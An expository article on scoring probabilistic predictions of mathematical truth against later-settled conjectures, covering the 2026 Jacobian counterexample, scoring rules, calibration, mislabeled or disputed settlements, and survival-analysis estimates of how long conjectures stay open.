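# Settled Conjectures as Delayed Ground Truth for Predicting Mathematical Truth

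## What does it mean to use a settled conjecture as a label?

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that someone has proposed as probably true without proving it. A proof deduces the statement from axioms, the accepted starting assumptions of mathematics. A single counterexample, meaning a case in which a general claim fails, is enough to refute the claim. Some conjectures stay open for weeks, others for centuries. A conjecture is settled once someone has proved it, refuted it, or shown that it is independent, meaning that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the chosen axioms.

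Mathematicians hold opinions about open conjectures long before anyone settles them, and they choose what to work on accordingly. A truth predictor is any person, formula or program that expresses such an opinion as a probability that a given statement is true. These probabilities would be most useful for statements whose answers nobody knows, which makes them hard to check. One remedy is to record the predictor's probabilities for conjectures that are open today, wait for mathematicians or AI systems to settle some of them, and grade the old probabilities against the results. Each settled conjecture then serves as what machine learning calls a label, the right answer attached to an example, which is used to score or train a predictor. These labels arrive late, sometimes by generations.

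### Why a probability for something already true or false

The truth of a mathematical statement is already fixed, unlike tomorrow's weather. Under the usual rules of probability, anything that follows logically from what one accepts has probability 1, so a perfect reasoner who accepted the axioms would already assign 1 to every provable statement, including those that no human has proved.

No actual reasoner can do this. For example, the decimal digit of π at position $10^{100}$ is fixed, but nobody has the computing power to find it, so 50% is a sensible probability that it is even. Someone who bet on "even" at 90% for a thousand such digits should expect to lose money. The probability describes how much a reasoner with limited time and computing power can tell about a statement whose truth is already fixed.

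Evidence about a conjecture is richer than evidence about a far-off digit. It includes proved special cases, searches that found no counterexample, and rough counting arguments. The Jacobian conjecture was false despite having all three.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes $n$ complex numbers and returns $n$ complex numbers, each a polynomial in the inputs. Its Jacobian determinant, computed from its partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near each point. Where the determinant is nonzero, the map has a local inverse. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, the chain rule forces the determinant to be a nonzero constant. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the converse holds, as van den Essen (2026) recounts in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant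 is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

A forecaster in early July 2026 had reasons to say yes. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, lists the main ones: Wang had proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree at most 2 in any number of variables, and Moh had verified it in two variables up to degree 100. Counting also seemed to help. The mathematician Terence Tao, on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), points out that for a map of degree seven in three variables, a constant determinant amounts to roughly 1,300 equations, while a polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. (The count is weaker evidence than it looks. It would equally "rule out" complicated maps that do have polynomial inverses, and those exist in abundance.)

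On July 19, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. With the shorthand $u = 1+xy$, the whole thing fits in three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= u^3 z + u(3u+1)\,y^2\\
F_2 &= y + 3u^2 xz + 3(3u+1)\,xy^2\\
F_3 &= x\,(2 - 3xy - x^2z)
\end{aligned}
$$

The reader can check by hand that three different points land in the same place. At $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ nearly every term vanishes, and the output is $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. At $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ the product $xy$ is $-\tfrac32$, so $u$ and $3u+1$ both equal $-\tfrac12$. Then

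$$F_1 = -\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14,\qquad F_2 = -\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8} = 0,\qquad F_3 = 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2} = 0.$$

The third point, $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$, needs almost no extra checking, because flipping the signs of $x$ and $y$ leaves $F_1$ unchanged and flips the signs of $F_2$ and $F_3$, which are zero anyway. All three points map to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so the map has no inverse.

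That leaves the determinant, which has to be the same at every point. Gao, building on a geometric explanation by David Speyer, breaks the map into steps whose determinants multiply. Keep $u = 1+xy$, write $\gamma = 2-3xy-x^2z$ and $w = \gamma u$, and then

$$C = \gamma x,\qquad P = -3w^2+4w+2\gamma,\qquad Q = -w^3+w^2+\gamma w.$$

Expanding these shows that $F = (Q/C^2,\ P/C,\ C)$. Now follow the determinant:

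- from $(x,y,z)$ to $(x,\gamma,u)$ it is $x^3$;
- from $(x,\gamma,u)$ to $(x,\gamma,w)$ it is $\gamma$;
- from $(x,\gamma,w)$ to $(C,P,Q)$ it is $2\gamma^2$;
- from $(C,P,Q)$ to $(C,\,P/C,\,Q/C^2)$ it is $1/C^3$.

The product is $2x^3\gamma^3/C^3$, which is 2 because $C = \gamma x$. Swapping the first and last outputs to match the published order changes the sign and gives $-2$. Dividing by $C$ requires $C \neq 0$, but the determinant of $F$ is a polynomial, so it must also equal $-2$ where $C = 0$.

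In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated July 20, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified both facts in Isabelle, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof. They also covered every larger number of variables, which only requires leaving the extra coordinates unchanged.

### A label has a date and an exact statement

The conjecture's correct label was "open" before July 19, 2026, but not a few days later. So a useful label depends on both the statement and the date. The time-indexed label $L(s,t)$ is the status of statement $s$ on date $t$, which can be proved, refuted, independent or open. Four dates go with it. The posing date is when someone first put the statement forward, and the settlement date is when its label stopped being "open". The prediction date is when the predictor committed to a probability. The cutoff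 is the date after which no information may reach the predictor, and it can be no later than the prediction date.

"Lag" can mean the time from posing a conjecture to settling it, or the time from predicting the answer to settling it. For the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, the first lag was 87 years, and the second was one day for a prediction made on July 18, 2026.

The date on a label is easy to get wrong. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude a couple of days after the announcement whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude disputed the premise, saying that no counterexample existed and the problem remained open. That answer was correct as a label for a date before July 19. Even the settlement date is slightly uncertain, since Gao dates the announcement to July 19 and Ramos and colleagues date it to July 20. Time zones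 could explain the difference, which would matter only for a predictor whose cutoff fell on one of those days.

The statement, the other half of $L(s,t)$, causes more trouble. "The Jacobian conjecture" names a family of statements, and the counterexample refuted only some of them.

| Statement | Label on July 18, 2026 | Label on November 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One variable | proved | proved |
| Two variables | open | open |
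| Three variables | open | refuted |
| Every number of variables | open | refuted |
| Every number of variables, polynomials of degree at most 2 | proved | proved |

The two-variable case is the oldest of them. MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* traces it to 1884, when Ludwig Kraus published it as his main result, with a flawed proof. Gao, in a revision of November 4, 2026, and *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps*, from the same month, both still describe it as open. Mathematicians have lower bounds on the degree of any counterexample. MathWorld gives a bound of 108, along with a claimed improvement to 125 whose author has asked for outside review.

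Some specialists, including Shreeram Abhyankar, used the name "Jacobian conjecture" for the two-variable statement alone. A forecaster who wrote "Jacobian conjecture, 90%" in that sense has not yet been wrong. Anyone collecting predictions therefore has to attach each one to a written-out statement, including its quantifiers, before the answer is known.

For scoring, the label "proved" becomes an outcome of 1 and "refuted" becomes 0, while "open" and "independent" give no outcome. A label can also be wrong. For example, *A Proof of the Plane Jacobian Conjecture* (Kuo, Parusinski and Paunescu, 2005) announced a proof of the two-variable case that September, but Parusinski withdrew it by the following January.

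### Scoring the forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against the outcome. Two are standard. If $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the statement being true and $o$ is the outcome, the Brier score is

$$(p-o)^2,$$

and the logarithmic score is $-\ln p$ if the statement turned out true and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it turned out false. Lower is better in both.

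A forecaster who had given the three-variable statement 90% receives a penalty of $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$ under the Brier rule and $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ under the logarithmic rule. A forecast of 50% would have received 0.25 and 0.69. Had the conjecture been true, the 90% forecast would have received only 0.01 and 0.11. The two rules differ most at the extremes. A 99% forecast receives 0.98 and 4.61, and a forecast of certainty receives 1 under Brier and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule. The case for an infinite penalty depends on how much one trusts the labels, since a single mistaken label could ruin the score of a predictor that was right.

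Both rules reward honesty. Suppose the forecaster really believes that the statement has probability $q$ but reports $p$. The Brier score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

whose derivative in $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the expected penalty is smallest when $p = q$. The same calculation works for the logarithmic score. Shading the number up to sound confident, or down to sound careful, makes the expected score worse.

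None of this shows that 90% was a bad forecast. If the forecaster gave 90% to ten unrelated conjectures, about one of them should turn out false, and this could be the one. A predictor is calibrated if, among all the statements to which it gives probability $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out true. One outcome is almost no evidence about calibration. Testing it requires many settled conjectures, preferably ones whose truth values are independent, unlike those of the three-variable and four-variable Jacobian statements.

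Calibration is also not enough, because a predictor can be calibrated without distinguishing true conjectures from false ones. If 700 of 1,000 settled conjectures were true, a predictor that answers 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular conjecture. Its average Brier score is 0.21. A second predictor gives 95% to half of the conjectures, of which 475 are true, and 45% to the other half, of which 225 are true. It is equally well calibrated, but it partly separates the true conjectures from the false ones, so its average score improves to about 0.15, a difference that a calibration check alone would miss.

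### "Is it true?" and "Will it be settled by then?"

People often confuse the question of whether a conjecture is true with the question of whether it will be settled by a given date. On January 1, 2026, a forecaster could have given the Jacobian conjecture a 90% chance of being true and only a 1% chance of being settled that year. It was disproved that year, so both forecasts favored the wrong outcome.

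Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and update forecasts, has examples of each kind. On the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* stood at 92% among 63 forecasters in December 2024. A separate timing question on Metaculus had, in November 2025, a median date of December 2059 for its solution, from 21 forecasters. There is no conflict between the two. Leaving aside independence, the connection is

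$$P(\text{proved by } T) = P(\text{true}) \times P(\text{proved by } T \mid \text{true}),$$

so someone who is 92% sure of the hypothesis, and who thinks that a true Riemann hypothesis has a 40% chance of a proof by 2050, should put "proved by 2050" at 37%. Reading that 37% as doubt about the hypothesis would be a mistake.

The 92% question is about the probability that the Riemann hypothesis is true, given that it is decided by 2100. This equals the unconditional probability only if the hypothesis is equally likely to be decided by then whether it is true or false.

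Other questions cover only timing or only truth. Metaculus' *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021) concerns the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The median forecast was 2047 among 26 forecasters, who gave a 15% probability to dates after 2311. Either a proof or a refutation would count, so the forecast doesn't indicate which is more likely. The Metaculus user pablo-csv asked only about truth in *Is Gilbreath's conjecture true?* Gilbreath's conjecture says that if you take the differences between successive primes, then the differences between those differences, and so on, ignoring signs, every resulting row starts with 1. The forecast, from five people, was 75%.

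Timing questions have the practical advantage of resolving on schedule. Anyone can score "proved by the end of 2050" on January 1, 2051, whether or not anyone has found a proof. But a good score may reflect skill at judging how much effort a problem will attract or how fast the tools are improving. We can grade judgement about truth only after the conjecture is settled, which may never happen.

### Why not use statements that are easier to check?

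A program can generate millions of mathematical statements, such as claims that some 20-digit number is prime or that two polynomial expressions are equal, and decide each one in a fraction of a second. This supplies plenty of labels, but nobody needs a probability for a statement that a computer can quickly decide, and skill at predicting such statements may not carry over to harder ones.

There is reason to expect that a predictor trained on easily generated general claims will do poorly on famous open conjectures. Among the easily generated claims, the false ones tend to fail early, so checking the first thousand cases predicts well which are true, and the predictor would learn to rely on that test. A famous conjecture that is still open has already passed it, since people would have noticed an early failure, so the test no longer separates the true from the false. In the Jacobian case,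 Wang's theorem had ruled out counterexamples in the smallest degrees, and the map that disproved the conjecture has degree seven. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, later reached essentially the same map with elementary algebra, but he already had Alpöge's answer when he began.

Conjectures that mathematicians have since settled were in this same position on the prediction date. The easy tests had been exhausted, and a predictor had to rely on something else. Now that the answers are known, we can compare its predictions with them.

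## When does a conjecture count as settled, and how often is the label wrong?

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which says, roughly, that among many points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than the number of points. About a week later, on May 28, Logical Intelligence announced in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) that it had translated the disproof into Lean, a proof-checking program. Alon, Bloom and colleagues gave a shorter, human-verified version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. On June 26 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced another Lean version, which assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

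A conjecture could count as settled when someone discovers an argument that resolves it, announces the result, posts the full argument, persuades the experts, publishes the argument in a journal, or verifies it with a proof checker. These events need not happen in that order.

The wait between posting and acceptance can be long when few people can read the proof. In early 2020, computer scientists posted a refutation of the Connes embedding conjecture, a 1976 claim in operator algebra. Quanta Magazine (2020) reported that operator algebraists now had the answer but still needed to translate the proof into terms they understood. Someone building a dataset that spring could have defended labeling the conjecture either "refuted" or "open".

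### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can blow up. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had passed a check in the proof assistant Lean, but still wrote "if the result holds up". *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026), finished no earlier than October 30, cites the proof as a preprint.

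| Event that changes the label | Label for "smooth flows stay smooth" on September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Discovery | refuted, since about September 5 by OpenAI's account |
| Announcement | refuted, since September 8 |
| Public posting | refuted, since September |
| Formal verification | refuted, since September |
| Expert acceptance | open |
| Journal publication | open |

The Clay Institute sets a stricter standard than any in the table. Its rules require a solution to appear in print, stand for two years and win general acceptance, so the Institute cannot treat the problem as solved before September 2028. Until experts have finished checking the proof, "refuted" is a provisional label, and a dataset should store it with the event that justifies it.

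Even the discovery date is in dispute. Alpöge, who found the Jacobian counterexample, had been working on the same problem with Tristan Buckmaster, who says that news of their result reached OpenAI before the company had its own proof. Scientific American reported that the two proofs follow a similar method, and that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied using the pair's prompts or proofs. OpenAI told reporters that it began work on September 1 after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved. The dispute is about credit rather than correctness, but it matters for forecasting because a human forecaster who had heard the same rumors could have "predicted" the outcome a week before the announcement.

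A careful dataset therefore needs two dates for each conjecture. Predictions should date from before anyone could have known the answer, and the outcome should come from the latest and best-checked evidence.

### Problems listed as open that someone had already solved

Thomas Bloom's website ErdosProblems.com catalogs the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that "open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one.

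That December, Feng and colleagues ran an AI research agent on the 700 problems still labeled open. They ended up with 13 meaningful answers, and for 8 of the 13 the literature already contained a solution. Those 8 are about 1% of the 700, but the true share of mislabeled problems is probably higher, because the agent could expose a wrong label only where it produced an answer that survived human checking. The literature search was the most laborious part of the project. At one point the team believed it had nine new solutions, but further searching and consultation cut that to five.

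Some of the old answers would have been very hard to find. The answer to problem 1089 is an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have noticed that it answered Erdős's question. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it, so the lag from posing to settlement is negative.

The outcome is right in cases like these, but the wrong date can make a predictor look far better than it is. A model that appears to forecast the outcome of problem 1089 in 2025 may have been trained on the 1981 paper.

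### Conjectures refuted on a technicality

Feng and colleagues also counted how often a correct answer addressed the wrong problem. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of the agent's answers, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had in mind. The other 50 (79% of the 63) relied on a reading he had not intended, often one that made the problem trivial. Most of these misreadings came from ambiguous terms, such as "convolution", which names two different operations. In a few cases someone had copied the problem wrongly. For problem 75, the site had copied Erdős accurately, but he had misstated his own question.

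Conjectures in new papers can also fail on trivial cases that their wording doesn't exclude. Jenne and colleagues gave GPT models a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent preprints, with a prompt that told them to read each conjecture in the spirit in which it was intended. Even so, one "counterexample", to a conjecture in number theory, was the trivial group, which has a single element. Another was a graph with a single vertex, which the model labeled a "literal counterexample". Whoever posed these conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases and didn't think to say so.

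To estimate how often imprecise wording was to blame, Jenne and colleagues asked a fresh copy of the same model whether each conjecture's authors had plausibly meant to exclude the counterexample without saying so. The first two of three rounds had produced 64 of the 70 counterexamples. The model attributed a significant portion of those 64 to imprecise wording and classified about 60% of them as objects that any specialist would try early on. No outside expert confirmed these classifications, so they are weaker evidence than the count by Feng and colleagues.

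If a one-vertex graph refutes a conjecture, the conjecture is false as written but still open as intended. A predictor that gave it a 95% chance of being true receives a Brier penalty of 0.9025, although its judgment of the mathematics may have been sound. Training on many such labels would teach the predictor to look for missing hypotheses. A referee would find that useful, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend three years on a conjecture wants to know about the repaired version. Each version should have its own label, as with the family of Jacobian statements.

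### Proofs that turn out to be wrong

Mathematicians have no reliable estimate of how many published proofs contain a fatal error. To get one, experts would have to recheck a random sample of papers line by line, which is slow and thankless work. Most known errors are in papers that other people tried to use, and nobody knows how representative those papers are.

Human graders in the Erdős project found fundamental flaws in 68.5% of the unpublished AI proofs they saw, although the AI agent's own checking component had passed all of them. Models have improved since December 2025, but AI review is still an unreliable basis for a label. In the study by Jenne and colleagues, a second copy of the model approved 84% of the proposed proofs and counterexamples, and the researchers warn that solver and reviewer may make the same mistakes.

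Mathematicians can also accept a flawed proof. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw that Kempe conceded he could not repair. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976.

The right label in 1885 was therefore "open", although almost anyone would have written "proved". This error would not have distorted a forecaster's score, because the theorem happens to be true. A 90% forecast made in 1878 would have received the correct Brier penalty of 0.01, even though the proof used to settle it was invalid.

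A wrong proof of a false statement is much worse. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner published faulty proofs of the Jacobian conjecture in the mid-twentieth century. Anyone who trusted such a proof of the general statement would have rewarded confident forecasts of "true" until July 2026.

Readers can check a short counterexample by hand, so errors in a refutation's reasoning rarely last. But a slip in the wording is most likely to matter when the counterexample is short.

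### A correct formal proof of the wrong statement

Proof assistants such as Lean prevent gaps in reasoning. The user writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the axioms and from theorems it has already checked, so it would have rejected Kempe's argument. A user who wants to skip a step has to write "sorry" in its place, and Lean flags it.

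Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In July 2025 someone posted a supposed Lean proof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. A reader soon noticed that the formal version had not excluded zero. Half of zero is zero, so a sequence that starts there never reaches 1, and the formal statement was false whether or not the conjecture is true. Mistranslation can also make a statement too easy to prove. For example, Lean's library defines any number divided by zero to be zero, and a careless translation may be provable only because of that definition.

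Formal verification can give only limited help with Erdős's problems because, as Feng and colleagues point out, many of the listed statements are flawed if taken literally. An expert still has to judge whether a verified proof answers the intended question.

A dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture shows how hard it can be to judge whether a conjecture is settled. (This is a different problem from Connes's embedding conjecture.) A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and reverse, and mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group. Different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. For example, the two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group if you add them with carrying and drop any carry off the left end, so that 01 + 01 = 10. They form a different group if you add them without carrying, so that 01 + 01 = 00. Both groups produce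 the same algebra, which is four separate copies of the complex numbers. Connes conjectured that different infinite groups never produce the same algebra if they both satisfy two technical conditions, ICC and property (T), the second of which makes a group unusually rigid.

On August 1, 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof, one of ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, describes how the construction works. It is a large-scale version of the carrying trick:

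1. Take a group $H$ and attach to it one of two commutative groups. In $D_1$, adding any element to itself gives zero. In $D_2$, some elements reach zero only after four copies.
2. The von Neumann algebra depends on $D_i$ only through an associated space of points, a measure of volume on that space, and the way $H$ moves the points around. OpenAI chose $D_1$ and $D_2$ so that these match, which makes the two algebras the same.
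3. No element of $H$ except the identity returns to the identity after finitely many repetitions. The combined group built from $D_2$ therefore has elements of order four, the one built from $D_1$ has none, and the two groups are different.

In a September paper, Nielsen called the disproof invalid. theHigherGeometer (2026) posted extracts from the abstract on the social network Mathstodon on September 13. Nielsen claims to have traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and found two independent ways in which the construction fails. Nielsen also formalized both objections in Lean, with no errors and no "sorry", and concludes that the conjecture is still open.

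Each side has Lean code that it says supports its case. Unless Lean is broken, it cannot prove both a statement and its negation, so at least one side's code must prove something other than what its author says it does. Rerunning the code will not show which, so someone has to compare the definitions of property (T), the von Neumann algebra and sameness in both files with the standard ones.

The other evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion, though not necessarily its proof. Zhou found a different pair of groups, mainly using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a draft by July 27, five days before OpenAI's announcement. The two groups in his pair share the same $H$ and $D$ and differ only in how $H$ acts on $D$. He checked selected parts in Lean and reviewed the argument himself. An unsigned manuscript on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von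 Neumann algebras*, gives another pair, built from whole-number vectors and matrices. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, also lists the conjecture as disproved, but it cites OpenAI's proof, so it is not a separate check.

"Refuted" is a better label than "open", which would be right only if all three constructions failed. The extracts from Nielsen's abstract concern only OpenAI's. A mistake in the strategy the three share would invalidate them all, but that strategy is standard Fourier analysis. The riskier steps, such as showing that the groups have property (T) and are distinct, vary between the papers. If Nielsen is right about OpenAI's groups, the main change would be to the date, which would move from August 1 to whenever the first valid construction appeared.

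### What a few wrong labels do to a calibration check

Suppose that a dataset has the wrong outcome for a random 5% of its statements. (This figure is an assumption. The real rate could be far lower for famous theorems and far higher for unreviewed AI output.) If a fraction $q$ of some group of statements is true, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, then the fraction that the dataset records as true is

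$$q' = q(1-\varepsilon) + (1-q)\varepsilon.$$

Now take a perfectly calibrated predictor and look at 1,000 statements at each level of confidence:

| Predictor says | Actually true | Recorded as true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 70% | 700 | 680 |
| 95% | 950 | 905 |
| 99% | 990 | 941 |

At 95%, the predictor appears to miss 95 times in 1,000 instead of 50, and half of those apparent misses are mistakes in the labels. With only about a hundred such statements, the gap between the stated 95% and the apparent accuracy of 90.5% is twice the standard error, so the predictor would start to look overconfident in a routine test. At 99%, the apparent misses per 1,000 rise almost sixfold, from 10 to 59.

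Label errors can also make a predictor look better calibrated than it is. If it gave 1,000 statements a 95% probability and all of them were true, it would be underconfident, but the dataset would record only 950 as true and its calibration would look perfect. A predictor trained to minimize its Brier score on these labels learns to assign 90.5% where it should assign 95%.

If the error rate is known, the formula can be run backwards:

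$$q = \frac{q'-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.905-0.05}{0.9} = 0.95.$$

The error rate $\varepsilon$ is hard to estimate. If experts rechecked 200 randomly chosen labels and found 10 mistakes, the error rate could still be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. Even if the 90.5% figure were exact, the true share could then be anywhere from 93% to 99%, so we could not use the dataset to tell an overconfident predictor from an underconfident one. This calculation also assumes that true and false statements are equally likely to be mislabeled, but the errors caused by refutations on a technicality are almost all conjectures that are true as intended and labeled "refuted".

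## How long does a label take to arrive?

Even if every label in a dataset were correct, most of the conjectures would have no label because they would still be open. Some labels take centuries to arrive. In *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, Trefethen (2026) recalls that Fermat's Last Theorem was open from 1637 to 1994 and the Poincaré conjecture from 1904 to 2002, while the twin prime conjecture dates back to at least 1849 and is still open. Anyone who plans to grade a predictor needs to know how many labels to expect in the next five or ten years, and famous cases are a poor guide to that.

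### Why the average over solved problems is too low

Suppose a historian has dates for five conjectures. Mathematicians settled two of them, after 10 and 40 years, and the other three are still open after 20, 60 and 100 years. The settled conjectures took 25 years on average, but this is much too low an estimate of the typical time to settle a conjecture, since two of the others have already been open for more than twice that long.

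The open conjectures are right-censored, meaning that the historian knows only a lower limit on each wait. Leaving them out biases the average toward short waits, since a conjecture that takes 200 years to settle is far more likely to still be open when the historian collects the data than one that takes 10. Assuming that all three will be settled tomorrow raises the average to 46 years, which is still too low.

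The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It uses each conjecture only for the ages at which someone was actually watching it:

- At 10 years, all five conjectures were under observation and one of them was settled. The surviving share, meaning the estimated fraction still open, falls to 4/5, or 0.80.
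- At 20 years, one open conjecture drops out of the sample, because nobody has seen what happens to it after that age. The surviving share stays at 0.80.
- At 40 years, three conjectures were left and one of them was settled. Two thirds survive this step, so the share falls to 0.80 × 2/3, or 0.53.

In general, if $n_i$ conjectures were open and under observation just before age $t_i$, and $d_i$ of them were settled at that age, the estimate is

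$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

In the example, the share of conjectures still open never drops below 0.53, so the estimated median wait is more than a century. Five conjectures are too few for a reliable estimate. The method also assumes that a conjecture posed 20 years ago will be as likely to be settled at age 40 as an older conjecture was at that age. This assumption becomes a serious problem in 2026.

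The hazard rate is the chance per year that an open conjecture is settled. If it is a constant $h$, the share still open after $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$, the average wait is $1/h$, and the half-life (the time until half are settled) is $\ln 2/h$, or about $0.69/h$. The estimate of $h$ is the number of settlements divided by the total years of observation. Here that is 2/230, or 0.9% a year, which gives an average wait of 115 years.

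### What the historical lists give

In December 2010, New Scientist published a forecast by Arbesman and Courtland for P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They estimated a roughly 50% chance that it would be solved by 2024, based on the distribution of times that 18 solved mathematical problems had stayed open. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, recount the argument that followed. One reader objected that the sample contained only solved problems, and a letter-writer argued that the number of mathematicians and the quality of their tools had changed too much for past solution times to predict future ones.

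*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists 61 conjectures proved since 1960, leaving out open and disproved ones. The median time from conjecture to proof is about 33 years. Estimates that include open conjectures are two to four times as long.

Hisano and Sornette based one of these estimates on about 160 conjectures from Wikipedia's list. They dropped 16 whose dates they couldn't establish, which left 60 settled and 84 open as of January 2012. A constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year fitted about as well as anything else they tried. From this rate, they estimated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024.

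That 41% looks like a mistake. Hisano and Sornette say that they combined the 0.01 rate with growth in the number of mathematicians, but they don't show the calculation, and a simpler one gives the same answer. Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely in 1971, 53 years before 2024, and

$$1 - e^{-0.01\times 53} = 0.41.$$

This is the right forecast for someone in 1971. By 2012 the problem had been open for 41 of the 53 years, so a forecast made then should cover only the remaining 12. At a constant rate of 0.01, the chance of a solution in 12 years is $1-e^{-0.12}$, or 11%. Letting the rate grow by 2% a year from 2012 raises the chance only to 13%. P versus NP was still open in August 2026, when Trefethen wrote. The Brier penalties are 0.25 for the 50% forecast, 0.17 for 41% and 0.01 for 11%, though a single outcome is weak evidence about which method is better.

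AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, made another estimate because its researchers hoped that mathematics might indicate how long open theoretical problems in AI will last. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes the method. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020, and computed a Kaplan–Meier curve. A constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years fits the curve closely. (The fit omits the last point, at 750 years, where the surviving share is zero and has no logarithm.)

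At a glance, "100 years" from Hisano and Sornette and "117 years" from AI Impacts seem to agree. But the first number is an average and the second is a half-life. In the same units they are far apart:

| | Hazard rate per year | Half-life | Average wait | Settled within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hisano and Sornette | 1.0% | 69 years | 100 years | 39% |
| Bergal | 0.6% | 117 years | 169 years | 26% |

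Someone who waits 50 years for labels on 1,000 such conjectures would receive about 390 on one estimate and 260 on the other.

Both estimates describe conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia. Bergal suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and more likely to remember very recent solutions. Either effect could make the waits look too short. Especially hard conjectures may also become more famous, which would make the waits look too long. Hisano and Sornette also worry about this, and think their list is missing many conjectures that lasted between a few years and a few decades. So a century probably overestimates the wait for an ordinary conjecture in a new paper, perhaps by a lot.

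### How growth hides long waits

Hisano and Sornette's main conclusion was that growth in mathematics makes the true distribution of waits almost impossible to recover from the record.

In their data the number of new conjectures grows by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population, and triples every 55 years. A conjecture can have waited 150 years only if someone posed it at least 150 years ago, when there were far fewer mathematicians to pose conjectures. Long waits would therefore be rare in the record even if most conjectures took centuries. If $f(\tau)$ is the true distribution of waits and $a$ is the growth rate, the distribution among conjectures settled so far is proportional to

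$$e^{-a\tau} f(\tau).$$

If the true hazard rate is 0.01 per year, $f(\tau)$ shrinks by 1% with each extra year of waiting and the growth factor shrinks by 2%, so the density of observed waits shrinks by 3%. The observed waits average about 33 years, while the true average is 100.

This also weakens a finding by Kang and colleagues, who saw no significant change in the time to proof over six decades and took that as evidence that knowledge grows at a steady pace. If the hazard rate doubled to 0.02, the true average wait would fall from 100 years to 50, but the average among settled conjectures would eventually fall only from 33 years to 25. A change of that size would be easy to miss in a sample of 61 conjectures whose waits range from 2 years to 387.

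Growth does supply a useful shortcut, however. If the number of open conjectures $N$ grows at rate $a$, and mathematicians settle $\lambda N$ of them each year, then the total settled over all past years is $\lambda N/a$. So

$$\frac{\text{settled}}{\text{open}} = \frac{\lambda}{a}.$$

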